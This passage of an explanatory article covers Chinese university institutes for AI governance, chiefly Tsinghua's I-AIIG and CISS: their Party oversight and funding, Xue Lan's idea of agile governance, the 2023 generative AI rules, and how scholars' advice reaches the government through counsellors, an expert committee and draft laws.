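# Chinese University Institutes for AI Governance and International Security

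## What these institutes are and where they stand in the Chinese system

University think tanks in China are policy research institutes whose staff publish papers, hold conferences and advise officials. This work resembles that of think tanks in other countries, but the staff work under the university's administration and its Communist Party committee. Since about 2019, several of these institutes have begun to study how states might govern artificial intelligence together, how it affects war and diplomacy, and whether it could cause harm on a national scale or larger. The two best known, the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), belong to Tsinghua University in Beijing. Peking University, also in Beijing, and Fudan University in Shanghai have similar institutes.

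These institutes are part of a crowded field. *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era* (Jargad, 2025) reports 429 Chinese think tanks in 2012 and 1,928 in 2022. The first number comes from a University of Pennsylvania index and the second from a Chinese directory, so they may not measure the same thing, but the Pennsylvania index alone also shows growth, to 1,413 in its 2020 edition. According to *China's Think Tank Fever (II)* (Qi, 2016), universities created more of these think tanks than anyone else. Qi considered the boom mainly a change of title, with little improvement in how the think tanks worked or what they wrote.

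### Who runs them

*Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024) sorts Chinese think tanks by their distance from the party-state (the Communist Party and the government together). "Official" think tanks are units of a Party or government body. "Civil" ones have no public parent institution and must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. University institutes fall in between as "semi-official" think tanks. They have more say over their own research than a government unit does, but a parent institution oversees them.

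Many of these institutes have no legal existence apart from their parent university. Peking University's *北京大学实体研究机构管理办法（试行）* (2018) sets trial rules for research institutes that carry the university's name and lack separate legal personality. Without approval, such an institute may not sign a legally binding document, take part in any profit-making activity or open a branch off campus. The standing committee of the university's Party committee decides whether to create the institute and who will direct it. Directors normally serve five-year terms, with a limit of two terms. The Party organization of the school the institute belongs to sends someone to sit in when the institute's leaders discuss major decisions, key appointments, important projects or large sums of money, and the school's Party secretary receives the minutes. The university reviews each institute every five years and can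 close one that fails the review.

Tsinghua University's *Prospective Researchers* divides the university's research institutions into three groups: those approved by a government agency, those approved by the university alone, and those run jointly with an outside organization. At the end of 2025, 426 of these institutions were operating. I-AIIG describes itself as a university-level institution that Tsinghua approved in April 2020, which suggests that it belongs to the second group.

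Like every state-funded Chinese university, the universities that house these institutes have both a president and a Party secretary, and the president works under the leadership of the university's Party committee. At 31 universities, including Tsinghua and Fudan, the Party's Central Committee has the final say on both posts (Kaiser 2026, *Solving Agency Problems in Chinese Universities*). The university Party committee then appoints deans, department heads and directors. Presidents often serve as deputy Party secretaries, and Party officials do a good deal of ordinary management, so Kaiser warns against treating academics and the Party as two separate camps.

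At CISS, for example, the director, Da Wei, is a professor of international relations. A deputy Party secretary of Tsinghua heads the management committee above him, according to CISS's staff list. The same list shows how leadership roles overlap. Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS, vice dean of I-AIIG and head of the university's international affairs office.

### Who pays

Funding comes from more varied sources than authority does. Kaiser notes that the state provides only part of Tsinghua's annual revenue, whereas many lesser universities depend on it entirely. Peking University's rules allow institutes to receive university funds, large donations and money from outside partners. The university's support normally stops after two funding cycles, and an institute whose donor withdraws must find another or close.

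Government commissions are another source of work. According to its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CISS carries out research projects for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) says it was founded with "strong support" from the Shanghai city government. Private business has mostly not funded university think tanks, and Qi found only a few that wealthy businessmen had endowed.

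One exception is the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies at Renmin University in Beijing, which was founded in 2013 with a grant from a Shanghai investment firm and still gets most of its money from private sources. Renmin's Party committee nevertheless supervises it. Grünberg and Stec think the committee probably has little effect on daily management or the choice of topics, but it can veto activities and open disciplinary proceedings. So who funds an institute is a weak guide to how freely it can speak.

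### Ministry think tanks and Western ones

Think tanks run by ministries are much closer to power than university institutes. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) belongs to the Ministry of State Security, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes as China's main foreign intelligence agency. A US government profile, the Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), noted that Chinese media rarely acknowledged the tie. The China Institute of International Studies serves the foreign ministry in a similar way. The ministry runs it directly and picks its leaders from former ambassadors, and its research departments partly mirror the ministry's regional desks. Much of what its roughly 200 employees write is never published. A university institute does not serve a single ministry in this way, and it also has teaching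 and academic publishing to do.

People do move between the two kinds of institute, though. Da Wei worked at CICIR for more than two decades and ran its Institute of American Studies from 2013 to 2017, according to CISS. Staff of both kinds also attend the same meetings. Nearly 30 experts attended a forum on AI and international security at Tsinghua in January 2026. CISS (2026) lists CICIR and the military's National Defense University among their employers, along with Peking, Fudan and Tongji universities.

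American think tanks also depend on funders, who can influence what gets studied, and their staff move in and out of government. One difference is the norm of independence. The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, describes an expectation that researchers will keep their analysis independent of funders, though this doesn't guarantee that they will. A more important difference, which Grünberg and Stec point out, is that Chinese think tanks lack the rivals with other political ties that strongly connected European and American think tanks have. The Unirule Institute of Economics, which five economists founded in 1993 to argue for market reform, had to close in 2019.

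Chinese scholars still have some freedom, within limits. Wu (2025), in *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking*, calls this "guided autonomy": foreign policy think tanks have little political independence but some latitude in the advice they give. Scholars can sometimes dissent in public too. Feng Yujun, a Russia specialist at Fudan, has repeatedly criticized Russia's invasion of Ukraine and urged China to keep its distance from Moscow, although official policy leans the other way.

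### The 2015 policy on "new-type think tanks"

The present rules of the game date from January 2015, when the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a set of guidelines that is available in English as DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Strengthening the Construction of New Types of Think Tanks* (2015). The first principle is that the Party manages think tanks. The guidelines define a think tank as a non-profit body that studies strategy and public policy in order to serve decisions by the Party and the government, and they set eight standards for it:

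- a stable organization that obeys the law
- a distinct, long-term field of research
- full-time researchers and recognized specialists
- secure funding
- channels for exchange and for passing on results
- a system for gathering information
- a charter and a governing structure
- good conditions for international cooperation

None of the eight concerns independence from government.

A separate passage of the guidelines directs universities to use their range of disciplines, concentration of talent and foreign contacts to build think tanks "that the Party and governments trust and use". Universities should also set up research bases on global and regional questions, and centers for China studies abroad. Researchers need permission to publish commissioned studies or findings that touch on national security, and supervising bodies must ensure that everything a think tank does conforms to the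 Party line. The guidelines also promise simpler approval for foreign exchanges and encourage private donations.

A year earlier, China's Ministry of Education had issued a plan to promote university think tanks, *中国特色新型高校智库建设推进计划* (2014). It gave them five jobs: strategic research, policy advice, training, guiding public opinion and public diplomacy. The ministry planned to give long-term support to a pool of more than 200 professors, who would send proposals to the central authorities. It wanted some of them to take temporary posts in government and international organizations. Research would be judged by its contribution to national needs, and publications would have to pass both political and quality checks. The plan's long list of priority subjects included global governance and relations among the great powers, but not AI. When Tsinghua approved I-AIIG six years later, the institute's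 stated purpose closely matched this model. It would offer "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in governing AI worldwide.

Chinese academics argued over how the policy would affect them. Menegazzi, in *Independence and influence*, read it as a sign that the leadership wanted tighter control, which might make think tanks more inclined to serve the Party's interests. Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, distinguishes between think tanks and university scholars, which the state has treated differently. From 2015 it raised think tanks' budgets and standing. After a 2016 speech by Xi Jinping on ideological work in universities, it tightened control over scholars by limiting their foreign travel and meetings with foreigners and vetting their publications more closely. The staff of a university think tank belong to both groups, so the state asks them for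 advice and foreign contacts while restricting how they can make those contacts.

The 2015 guidelines call for "research without forbidden zones, and propaganda with discipline". Scholars at these institutes can therefore expect more freedom in a study for officials than in an article for the public, and their published work may contain only the more cautious part of what they think.

### The main institutes

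The table includes some bodies that are not university think tanks. The two Shanghai policy institutes report to the city government, and Mokry places the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies relatively far from the central leadership for that reason. Both institutes are included because their scholars work on the same questions as university scholars, often with the same partners. Tongji University, also in Shanghai, is included because of its scholars.

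| Institution | Founded | Head, or body in charge | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-AIIG, Tsinghua University | 2020 | Xue Lan | International governance of AI |
| CISS, Tsinghua University | 2018 | Da Wei | International security; AI since 2019 |
| Institute of International and Strategic Studies, Peking University | 2013, from a center of 2007 | Wang Jisi (founding president) | Foreign policy and strategy |
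| CGAIG, Fudan University | 2025 | Secretariat at the Fudan Development Institute | AI governance, with attention to developing countries |
| Tongji University | 1907 | Ministry of Education | Scholars there take part in work on AI and security |
| Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | 1960 | City of Shanghai | Foreign policy and global governance |
| Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences | 1958 | City of Shanghai | Social sciences and public policy |

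### Three kinds of talks

Much of these institutes' work abroad consists of closed meetings, which diplomats classify by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, like those Chinese and American officials held on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track 1.5 talks mix outside experts with officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity. Track 2 talks include only outside experts, so no participant can commit a government to anything.

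CISS works mainly on Track 2. CISS says it held 14 rounds of dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between October 2019 and June 2026. It also ran four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization in Geneva. The summary of those meetings recommends inviting people from defense and foreign policy bodies as observers, which would move the series toward Track 1.5.

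Such talks can continue when official relations are bad, and participants can try out ideas with little risk. However, "private expert" describes Chinese participants only loosely. Grünberg and Stec report that Chinese think tanks must keep their messages to foreign audiences in line with official positions, even in Track 2. They also report that Chinese researchers complain about this because a set message rarely persuades a foreign audience.

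### The official line and two terms

Scholars at these institutes write within an official position built on the formula "balancing development and security", which means that China should promote AI and contain its dangers without giving up one for the other. (The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety.) The formula is loose enough for scholars to cite it in favor of either stricter testing or lighter rules. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which holds that AI should stay under human control, that governments should test and grade systems by risk, that developing countries should have a larger voice, and that no group of states should block others from the technology. It also backs talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference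 in Shanghai where Fudan's center was launched. It turns those principles into 13 points on matters such as computing infrastructure, open-source software, technical standards, safety and help for poorer countries.

Two terms recur in debates over AI's dangers. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, oversee or stop an AI system. *Catastrophic risk* means the possibility of harm on the scale of a nation or of humanity, though authors set the threshold differently.

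## Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance

I-AIIG's main idea and much of its public commentary come from its dean, Xue Lan. He holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University. Between 2000 and 2018 he rose from associate dean to dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, and he now also heads Schwarzman College, the university's international master's program. Caixin's *财新亚洲愿景论坛2024*, a speaker list from a business forum, also identifies him as a counsellor of the State Council. He chairs the national expert committee on AI governance and sits on a United Nations committee on public administration. Because Xue holds so many posts, an official who consults him is not necessarily consulting I-AIIG, and it is hard to separate the institute's influence from his.

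### People, partners and money

The institute brings in computer scientists as well as policy scholars. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, chairs its academic committee, according to I-AIIG's *The Institute for AI International Governance of Tsinghua University*. I-AIIG's *Research Fellows* lists Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, and Zhou Bowen, who became head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2024. Vice dean Xiao Qian also holds a post at CISS, which links the institute to Tsinghua's security scholars. Another vice dean, Liang Zheng, led a delegation to the robot maker Leju Robotics in April 2026, I-AIIG reports.

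Abroad, the institute works mostly with universities and international organizations. Its *International Cooperation Network* lists several UN agencies, universities in Melbourne, Munich, Singapore and Hong Kong, and government bodies in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia.

There is little evidence about I-AIIG's funding. An older version of its website had a menu that sorted its research into government projects, company projects and independent research. Those headings suggest that both the state and private firms have commissioned work, but they don't show how much either paid.

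### Agile governance

Xue's main idea starts from what scholars call the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the rules for it. In an interview with the podcast host Kaiser Kuo, he said that regulators normally gather all the evidence, try to leave no gaps, consult experts and the people affected, and then take the text through a formal procedure. By the time they finish, AI has changed. Kuo's *Agile Governance* records Xue's alternative, which is to keep the aims of governance but give up the slow method.

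He described three parts of this approach at a panel in Washington in April 2026, transcribed in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He said governments should act quickly, accept that a rule will have gaps, and update it later. They should work with companies on risks and stop playing "cat and mouse" with them. They should also avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests".

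The case for regulators working with companies is that each side may lack information it needs. In a 2024 speech translated by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Xue said that companies may not know what worries regulators most, while regulators may not see what risks a new technology will bring. If so, a regulator who only looks for violations will miss dangers that nobody has yet noticed.

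To act fast, regulators also need a way to choose among tools. In *人工智能敏捷治理实践*, Xue, Jia and Zhao propose classifying AI risks by the features of each industry and matching each class to a "toolbox" of policies. A regulator would identify a case's class and pick a combination of policies from its toolbox instead of designing a response from scratch.

Xue pairs agility with what he calls adaptive governance, or learning by doing. He says China began with general principles, then passed basic laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and then wrote specific rules as new kinds of AI appeared. But the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, two years before China published its principles for governing AI, and legislators have since revised it to cover AI directly. Still, China has so far built its system piece by piece, whereas the European Union put most of its rules into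 a single AI Act.

Hua's *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* traces the term "agile governance" to a World Economic Forum white paper of January 2018, and the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 also calls for an "agile" approach. Xue worked the idea into Chinese policy thinking, where it fits well with the official formula of balancing development and security.

### A test case: the 2023 rules on generative AI

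Xue's example of a specific rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and took public comments until 10 May. It issued the final text jointly with six other government bodies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August.

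| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI services for the public in China | The same, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use that involves no such service |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is truthful, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
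| Forbidden output | Providers must retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to stop a repeat | Providers must act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Review before launch | Security assessment and algorithm filing for all public services | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or suspension | Warnings, orders to correct, or suspension, with no fine |

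The timetable fits Xue's advice to move quickly, and companies can tell from the word "interim" to expect changes. The softer penalties fit his preference for nudges. Several changes also replaced duties that no developer could have met, such as a strict duty of accuracy, which every provider would have breached because language models sometimes produce false statements.

Cooperation is harder to prove from the two texts. Regulators asked for comments and then conceded most points that a company would have cared about, but successful lobbying would look the same from outside. The leniency applied mainly to technical quality, while political control stayed strict. Both versions require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, and services with political reach still need an assessment before launch.

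The government has at times added new rules instead of revising old ones. For example, separate requirements to label AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

### Does this favor industry?

One objection is that a rule written in a hurry, with help from the companies it covers, and then enforced gently will tend to suit those companies. The changes between April and July 2023 are consistent with that, and I-AIIG's own work also gives the objection some support. In its 2025 annual overview, *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance*, the institute complains that voluntary initiatives by the technology community around the world have not led to enforceable safety limits, and that safety work is badly underfunded. Yet the same overview praises a set of voluntary safety commitments that leading Chinese companies signed in July 2025 as a step from principle to practice, and Xue cited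 those commitments in Washington as part of China's system for regulating risk.

Xue replies that a thorough rule protects nobody if it arrives too late. Regulators also need knowledge that only companies have, and agile governance keeps heavy punishment for serious cases. He does not want companies to decide how AI develops, however. He told *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that society "cannot simply resign itself to being pushed along" by model developers, in an interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy. As a partial remedy, I-AIIG's overview suggests turning voluntary pledges into commitments that outsiders can audit and verify.

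This reply works well for harms that appear early and that later rules can repair, such as misleading advertising or unfair prices on shopping platforms. It works less well for irreversible harms, because updating the rules later would not undo them. Xue noted in 2024 that misusing AI is cheap while preventing misuse is expensive, which is a reason not to wait for problems to appear. He has since moved some way toward prevention. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026) calls for more forward-looking research and for policies prepared in advance.

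Flexible rules can also hurt companies, because officials who are free to be lenient can suddenly become severe. Kuo's interview discussed Chinese regulators' 2021 crackdown on the country's internet companies, and whether it was a failure of the model or "agility of a different kind". Xue seems aware of the problem. In 2024 he listed worries about unstable capital-market policy among the reasons investors in Chinese AI think short-term, and he asked for governance that would be both "predictable" and "agile". Those two aims conflict, and asking for both does not settle how much of one to give up for the other.

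### What the institute publishes

The 2025 overview is about ten pages long and makes four recommendations. It describes global AI governance that year as superficially prosperous, with many summits and declarations but few binding results. I-AIIG gives four reasons: the technology changes too fast for stable rules, policymakers treat development and regulation as opposites, rivalry between states crowds out cooperation, and regulators lack the tools to assess complicated systems.

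Its main proposal is an index that would measure how well each country combines AI development with AI governance. A country might have strong technology but weak regulation, or the reverse. I-AIIG hopes the scores would give governments shared facts, show them where to invest and make national systems easier to connect. It also recommends regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), regular safety talks between rival states, and a larger role for scientists and industry bodies.

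The overview does not list the index's proposed indicators or their weights, which would determine the ranking. An index that rewards "coordinating development and governance" uses China's preferred formula as its standard. A government that cared more about civil liberties, or about strict limits on the most powerful models, would build a different index.

Also in November 2025, I-AIIG published *Advancing Inclusive Global AI Development through Jointly Built and Shared AI Infrastructure* (2025), whose title states its proposal. According to the overview, the subject matters to I-AIIG because good computing resources are scarce and increasingly cluster along geopolitical lines, and data centers strain electricity grids. Countries that can't afford their own would have to share or go without.

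Much of the academic work the institute lists has little to do with diplomacy. One paper finds that people contact their government less when AI answers them, and that the drop is larger when the AI learns from data than when it follows fixed rules. Others study what the public expects of AI and why some governments adopt it faster than others.

### The annual forum

I-AIIG held its first International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in December 2020, with support from the UN Development Programme. The 2025 forum took place at the University of Melbourne in Australia on 27 and 28 November. Tsinghua hosted it with Melbourne, the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, under the title "Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits?" According to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025), nearly 100 experts from six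 countries took part, along with people from the UN, Microsoft, Google and China Telecom.

Xue chaired the plenary session, where the speakers disagreed about what to worry about. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that deploying systems nobody understands could lead to accidents on the scale of Chernobyl. He suggested regulating AI like other products, overseeing risky systems as governments oversee medicines and nuclear power, or redesigning AI so that people can verify its behavior. Jeannie Paterson, a Melbourne law professor, called for more attention to present harms such as damage to young people's mental health. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore said that companies publicly welcome regulation but then resist concrete proposals, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to regulate in partnership with them. Gong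 Ke, from a laboratory in Tianjin, focused on China's "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy by 2030.

A session like this lets Chinese scholars present their views to a foreign audience and hear blunt criticism in return, but it does not bind anyone. It is much more like an academic conference than the closed Track 2 meetings that CISS runs, and it reaches a wider audience.

### Xue on China's responsibility and the state of global governance

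In 2026 Xue turned increasingly to China's role in the world. He told *People's Daily* in July that earlier industrial revolutions reached China only after their technologies had matured, when other countries had already gone through the painful early adjustments. This time, he said, China is in the leading group and must help work out how to adjust, as Britain and other early industrial countries once did. He saw "little reason to expect more" from the United States for now. He also said openly that China would benefit from helping poorer countries adopt AI, because its companies would win business there and learn from new uses.

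Xue's speech at a Tsinghua conference, published that same month, addressed why useful AI often goes unused. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) compared today's models to early car engines. Cars changed society only after roads, fuel stations, insurance, driving licenses and traffic laws had developed. Similarly, AI that can read medical scans still needs someone to take responsibility for mistakes. On this view, governance is part of what makes a technology usable, which helps explain why Xue rejects the choice between promoting AI and regulating it.

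His longest statement on global governance came in October. Xue (2026) argues in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* that the world lacks a middle layer with both legitimacy and the power to act. The UN has legitimacy but works slowly, summits set agendas that bind no one, and companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. He adds that leading powers are splitting into camps, that computing power and training data remain concentrated in a few countries and languages, and that states don't recognize one another's methods for testing AI models. He calls the last problem a matter of survival now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find serious software vulnerabilities on their own.

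Xue hopes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and 29 countries founded in July 2026, will serve as the middle layer. He wants it to begin by getting members to accept each other's safety tests and by training people in developing countries to use open-source models. He favors having China and the United States start with a system for notifying each other of risks from the most advanced models.

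His tone changes with his audience. In Washington he said that China's regulation "still has weaknesses and problems" and called the idea of a US-China AI race inaccurate. In *People's Daily* he said that no other country was as proactive as China in guiding AI, and in October he accused technologically leading countries of using talk of governance to disguise a technology blockade. The August article with Chen Ying, also in *People's Daily*, opens each of its four parts with a quotation from Xi Jinping. But Xue can also be frank at home, as in 2024, when he told a Chinese conference that many of the country's language models were little more than shells around foreign open-source ones.

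Some of Xue's positions hardly change between settings, including his views that governance lags behind the technology and that China and the United States should cooperate on safety. In the October essay, he also acknowledges a gap in his own plan. He wants the UN, standards bodies and the great powers each to handle the questions they are best at, but asks how a deal between two powers would become a rule for everyone else. He warns that without an answer, dividing the work this way would only make global governance more fragmented.

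## How scholars' advice reaches the government

Xue Lan advises the Chinese government as a State Council counsellor and as chair of a national expert committee. Other scholars send officials confidential reports, lecture to the Party leadership or draft whole laws. Some of these channels leave almost no public record, so a private memo is much harder to trace than a committee's published text.

### Commissioned research

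A ministry that lacks expertise can ask an institute to study a question. CISS does such studies for three ministries, but its list of those ministries does not show which projects dealt with AI.

A better-documented commission, described in Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which links companies, universities and government bodies, to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. A think tank under the industry ministry led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

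The committee decided to study recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the detection of illegal content. It held workshops with academics and companies, wrote a pledge for companies to sign and collected examples of deepfake software. It also drafted technical requirements for news recommendation, and by 2020 the alliance had turned them into a certification scheme. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the areas that needed new rules, and the CAC completed a regulation on each by the end of 2022. Outsiders know about the committee's first year mainly from a slide deck on the alliance's website.

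Scholars also help at the drafting stage. The CAC has long experience of controlling online content but less technical and legal expertise, so it may consult more than 100 experts on one regulation. Some comment at workshops, others write reports on request, and a few draft clauses. The CAC bureau in charge then sends its text to the agency's other bureaus and to other ministries, publishes a draft for comment, and consults the ministries again before finalizing the text. Bureau heads may rely on experts they already know, so a scholar's influence can depend on which bureau is writing the rule.

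### Internal references and counsellors

Scholars often initiate an internal reference (*neican*) themselves, condensing an argument into a few pages and submitting it through their university or think tank. Offices that serve the leadership pass some of these reports up to leaders. A leader may then write an instruction on the report, ranging from "I have read this" to an order for a ministry to act. Universities count such instructions as achievements, so scholars have a career reason to write for officials and to tell colleagues when a leader has responded.

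Neither the reports nor leaders' written instructions about them normally become public, so outsiders can rarely connect either to a decision on AI. A scholar's claim that a leader endorsed a report is weak evidence of influence on its own, because it does not show what the leader wrote or whether any ministry changed its policy.

Counsellors have a more formal position. The premier appoints them to investigate questions and send proposals to the government, but they cannot make policy. Xue is the clearest example in AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls him an important outside adviser to the State Council. His title shows that he has access, but not what he recommended or whether the government followed his advice.

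### Lectures to the Politburo

The Politburo, a group of about two dozen top Party leaders, regularly holds "collective study sessions" in which an expert explains a subject and makes recommendations, the members discuss it, and Xi Jinping speaks. The official report of each session focuses on Xi's speech and includes little or nothing of what the expert said.

Gao Wen, a computer scientist who directs a major AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University, lectured at the first session on AI, in October 2018. He later became one of the first prominent Chinese scientists to write about catastrophic risk. Sheehan (2024) reports in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human abilities. The paper argued that the result would be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures. No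 public evidence shows that Gao raised this danger with the Politburo in 2018.

Gao also gave advice publicly. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (2021), Liu, Yang and Gao recommended extending oversight in stages as AI advanced and building ethics bodies at several levels. China later adopted a similar system, but the science ministry published its own draft on research ethics in July 2021, so officials were already working on the subject when the article came out.

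Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, rather than a scholar from Tsinghua or Peking University, lectured at the second session, in April 2025. Singer and colleagues note that the official account of the session contained a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. They take this as a hint that the scholars who worry most about advanced AI may be influencing the leadership. The wording could equally reflect Zheng's advice, a ministry's briefing or the work of Xi's own staff.

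### The national expert committee

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee is a better test because it publishes its texts. The office in charge of China's 2017 national AI plan set up the committee, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. Besides Xue, its members include Zeng Yi, who researches brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The committee's main task for 2019 was to write a set of governance principles. According to the official announcement, it invited suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted a range of parties before publishing the text on 17 June. Zhang (2019), *New principles in place for future AI growth*, in the state newspaper *China Daily*, presented the principles as a framework for scientists and lawmakers.

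DigiChina's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* gives the eight principles in English. They cover harmony, fairness, inclusiveness, privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance, which is Xue's favorite idea. The text is mild on control. AI systems should "continuously improve" their controllability and gradually become open to audit and supervision. This makes control a technical quality for engineers to raise over time and gives no one the right to switch a system off.

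The committee went much further two years later. After another round of research, drafting and consultation, it issued a set of ethical norms on 25 September 2021, with six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published the English version as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The norms give people the right to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction and to terminate an AI system "at any time". The same clause requires everyone to ensure "that AI is always under human control". But the norms include no penalties and no description of how anyone would enforce them.

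Several phrases from the two texts later appeared in documents with more authority. The committee had taken one of these phrases from Xi.

| Wording | Earlier text | Later text | Status of the later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be safe, reliable and controllable | Xi's speech, 2018 | Committee's principles, 2019 | Voluntary |
| AI should aim at humanity's common well-being, while protecting social security and people's rights | Committee's principles, 2019 | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Diplomatic proposal |
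| "Agile governance" | Committee's principles, 2019 | Party and State Council opinions on research ethics, 2022 | Policy guidance |
| AI should always remain under human control | Committee's norms, 2021 | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Diplomatic proposal |
| Protect privacy and security; ensure controllability and trustworthiness | Committee's norms, 2021 | AI ethics review measures, 2026 | Binding |

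In the Chinese text of Xi's 2023 initiative, the clauses on common well-being and on protecting society and people's rights repeat the committee's first principle almost word for word. Sheehan reads the clause on human control as a sign that top leaders had endorsed a position previously held by one ministry's advisers. However, the initiative does not bind Chinese companies.

In 2026, the industry ministry and nine other government bodies issued binding trial measures on the ethical review of AI research and development. The 2023 version of China's general measures for reviewing scientific research had listed five principles: human well-being, respect for life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness. The Chinese text of the 2026 measures repeats those five and adds two for AI, protecting privacy and security and ensuring controllability and trustworthiness. Both additions use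 the same characters as two headings in the committee's 2021 norms. The opening articles of the 2026 measures and the 2021 norms also both list "fairness, justice, harmony, and safety" in that order. These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the drafters probably worked from the committee's text.

China's new rules on AI ethics review dropped the strongest part of the earlier wording. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes a full translation. Under controllability, reviewers must ask whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" a system's basic operation. The list of questions for reviewers does not mention a right to terminate the system at any time, and the phrase "always under human control" is gone.

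The measures add a review procedure. Universities and companies whose AI work falls under the measures must have an ethics committee, which normally decides within 30 days whether a project may go ahead. Some kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts. A committee can suspend or end a project if its risks change, so the power to stop belongs to the project's reviewers, whereas the 2021 norms had given it to people in general.

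The committee's connection to the science ministry may help explain why binding rules took so long. Sheehan (2023) points out in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the ministry did not co-sign the regulations on recommendation algorithms or synthetic content. The CAC led both and cared most about what people saw online. The experts' language did enter binding rules on research ethics, where their own ministry had a leading role.

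### Draft laws written by scholars

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft AI law for China's legislature. Scholars expected the law to bring together China's separate rules on AI. Sheehan thought a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by another six to 18 months of revision.

Scholars began drafting their own versions of an AI law. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, published a model law in August 2023. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) shows that the model law came out of a research project on AI ethics review in China. The group proposed a national AI agency and a "negative list" of risky activities that would need a permit, with lighter rules for everything else. In March 2024 a second group, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political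 Science and Law, released another draft. It placed heavier duties on "critical" AI, including systems used in essential infrastructure.

A draft law can influence officials in ways an article cannot. Its writers have to decide who must do what, which agency will supervise compliance and what happens to violators. Legislators can then borrow a clause without adopting the rest, and companies and other scholars can object to exact wording before the government commits itself.

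Neither draft had become law by late 2026, and China still had no comprehensive AI statute. The State Council's plan for 2024 again listed a draft AI law, but the plan for 2025 referred only to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Meanwhile, the government continued with narrower measures, such as the 2025 labeling rules and the 2026 ethics review measures. The scholars may have influenced some of these measures, but a general resemblance would not prove it, because ideas such as classifying AI by risk were already common in China and Europe.

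### How scholars built the China AI Safety and Development Association

Some scholars have also created the institutions through which they advise. At a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, which China attended, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Some of China's leading AI scholars wanted a Chinese counterpart. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and describe how the scholars got one.

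Several Chinese speakers publicly welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. In July, the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of its top leaders on economic and social policy, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Sheehan notes that the call appears beside passages on food, drugs and biological hazards, which suggests that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The call gave supporters an official phrase to cite, although it did not mention a new institute.

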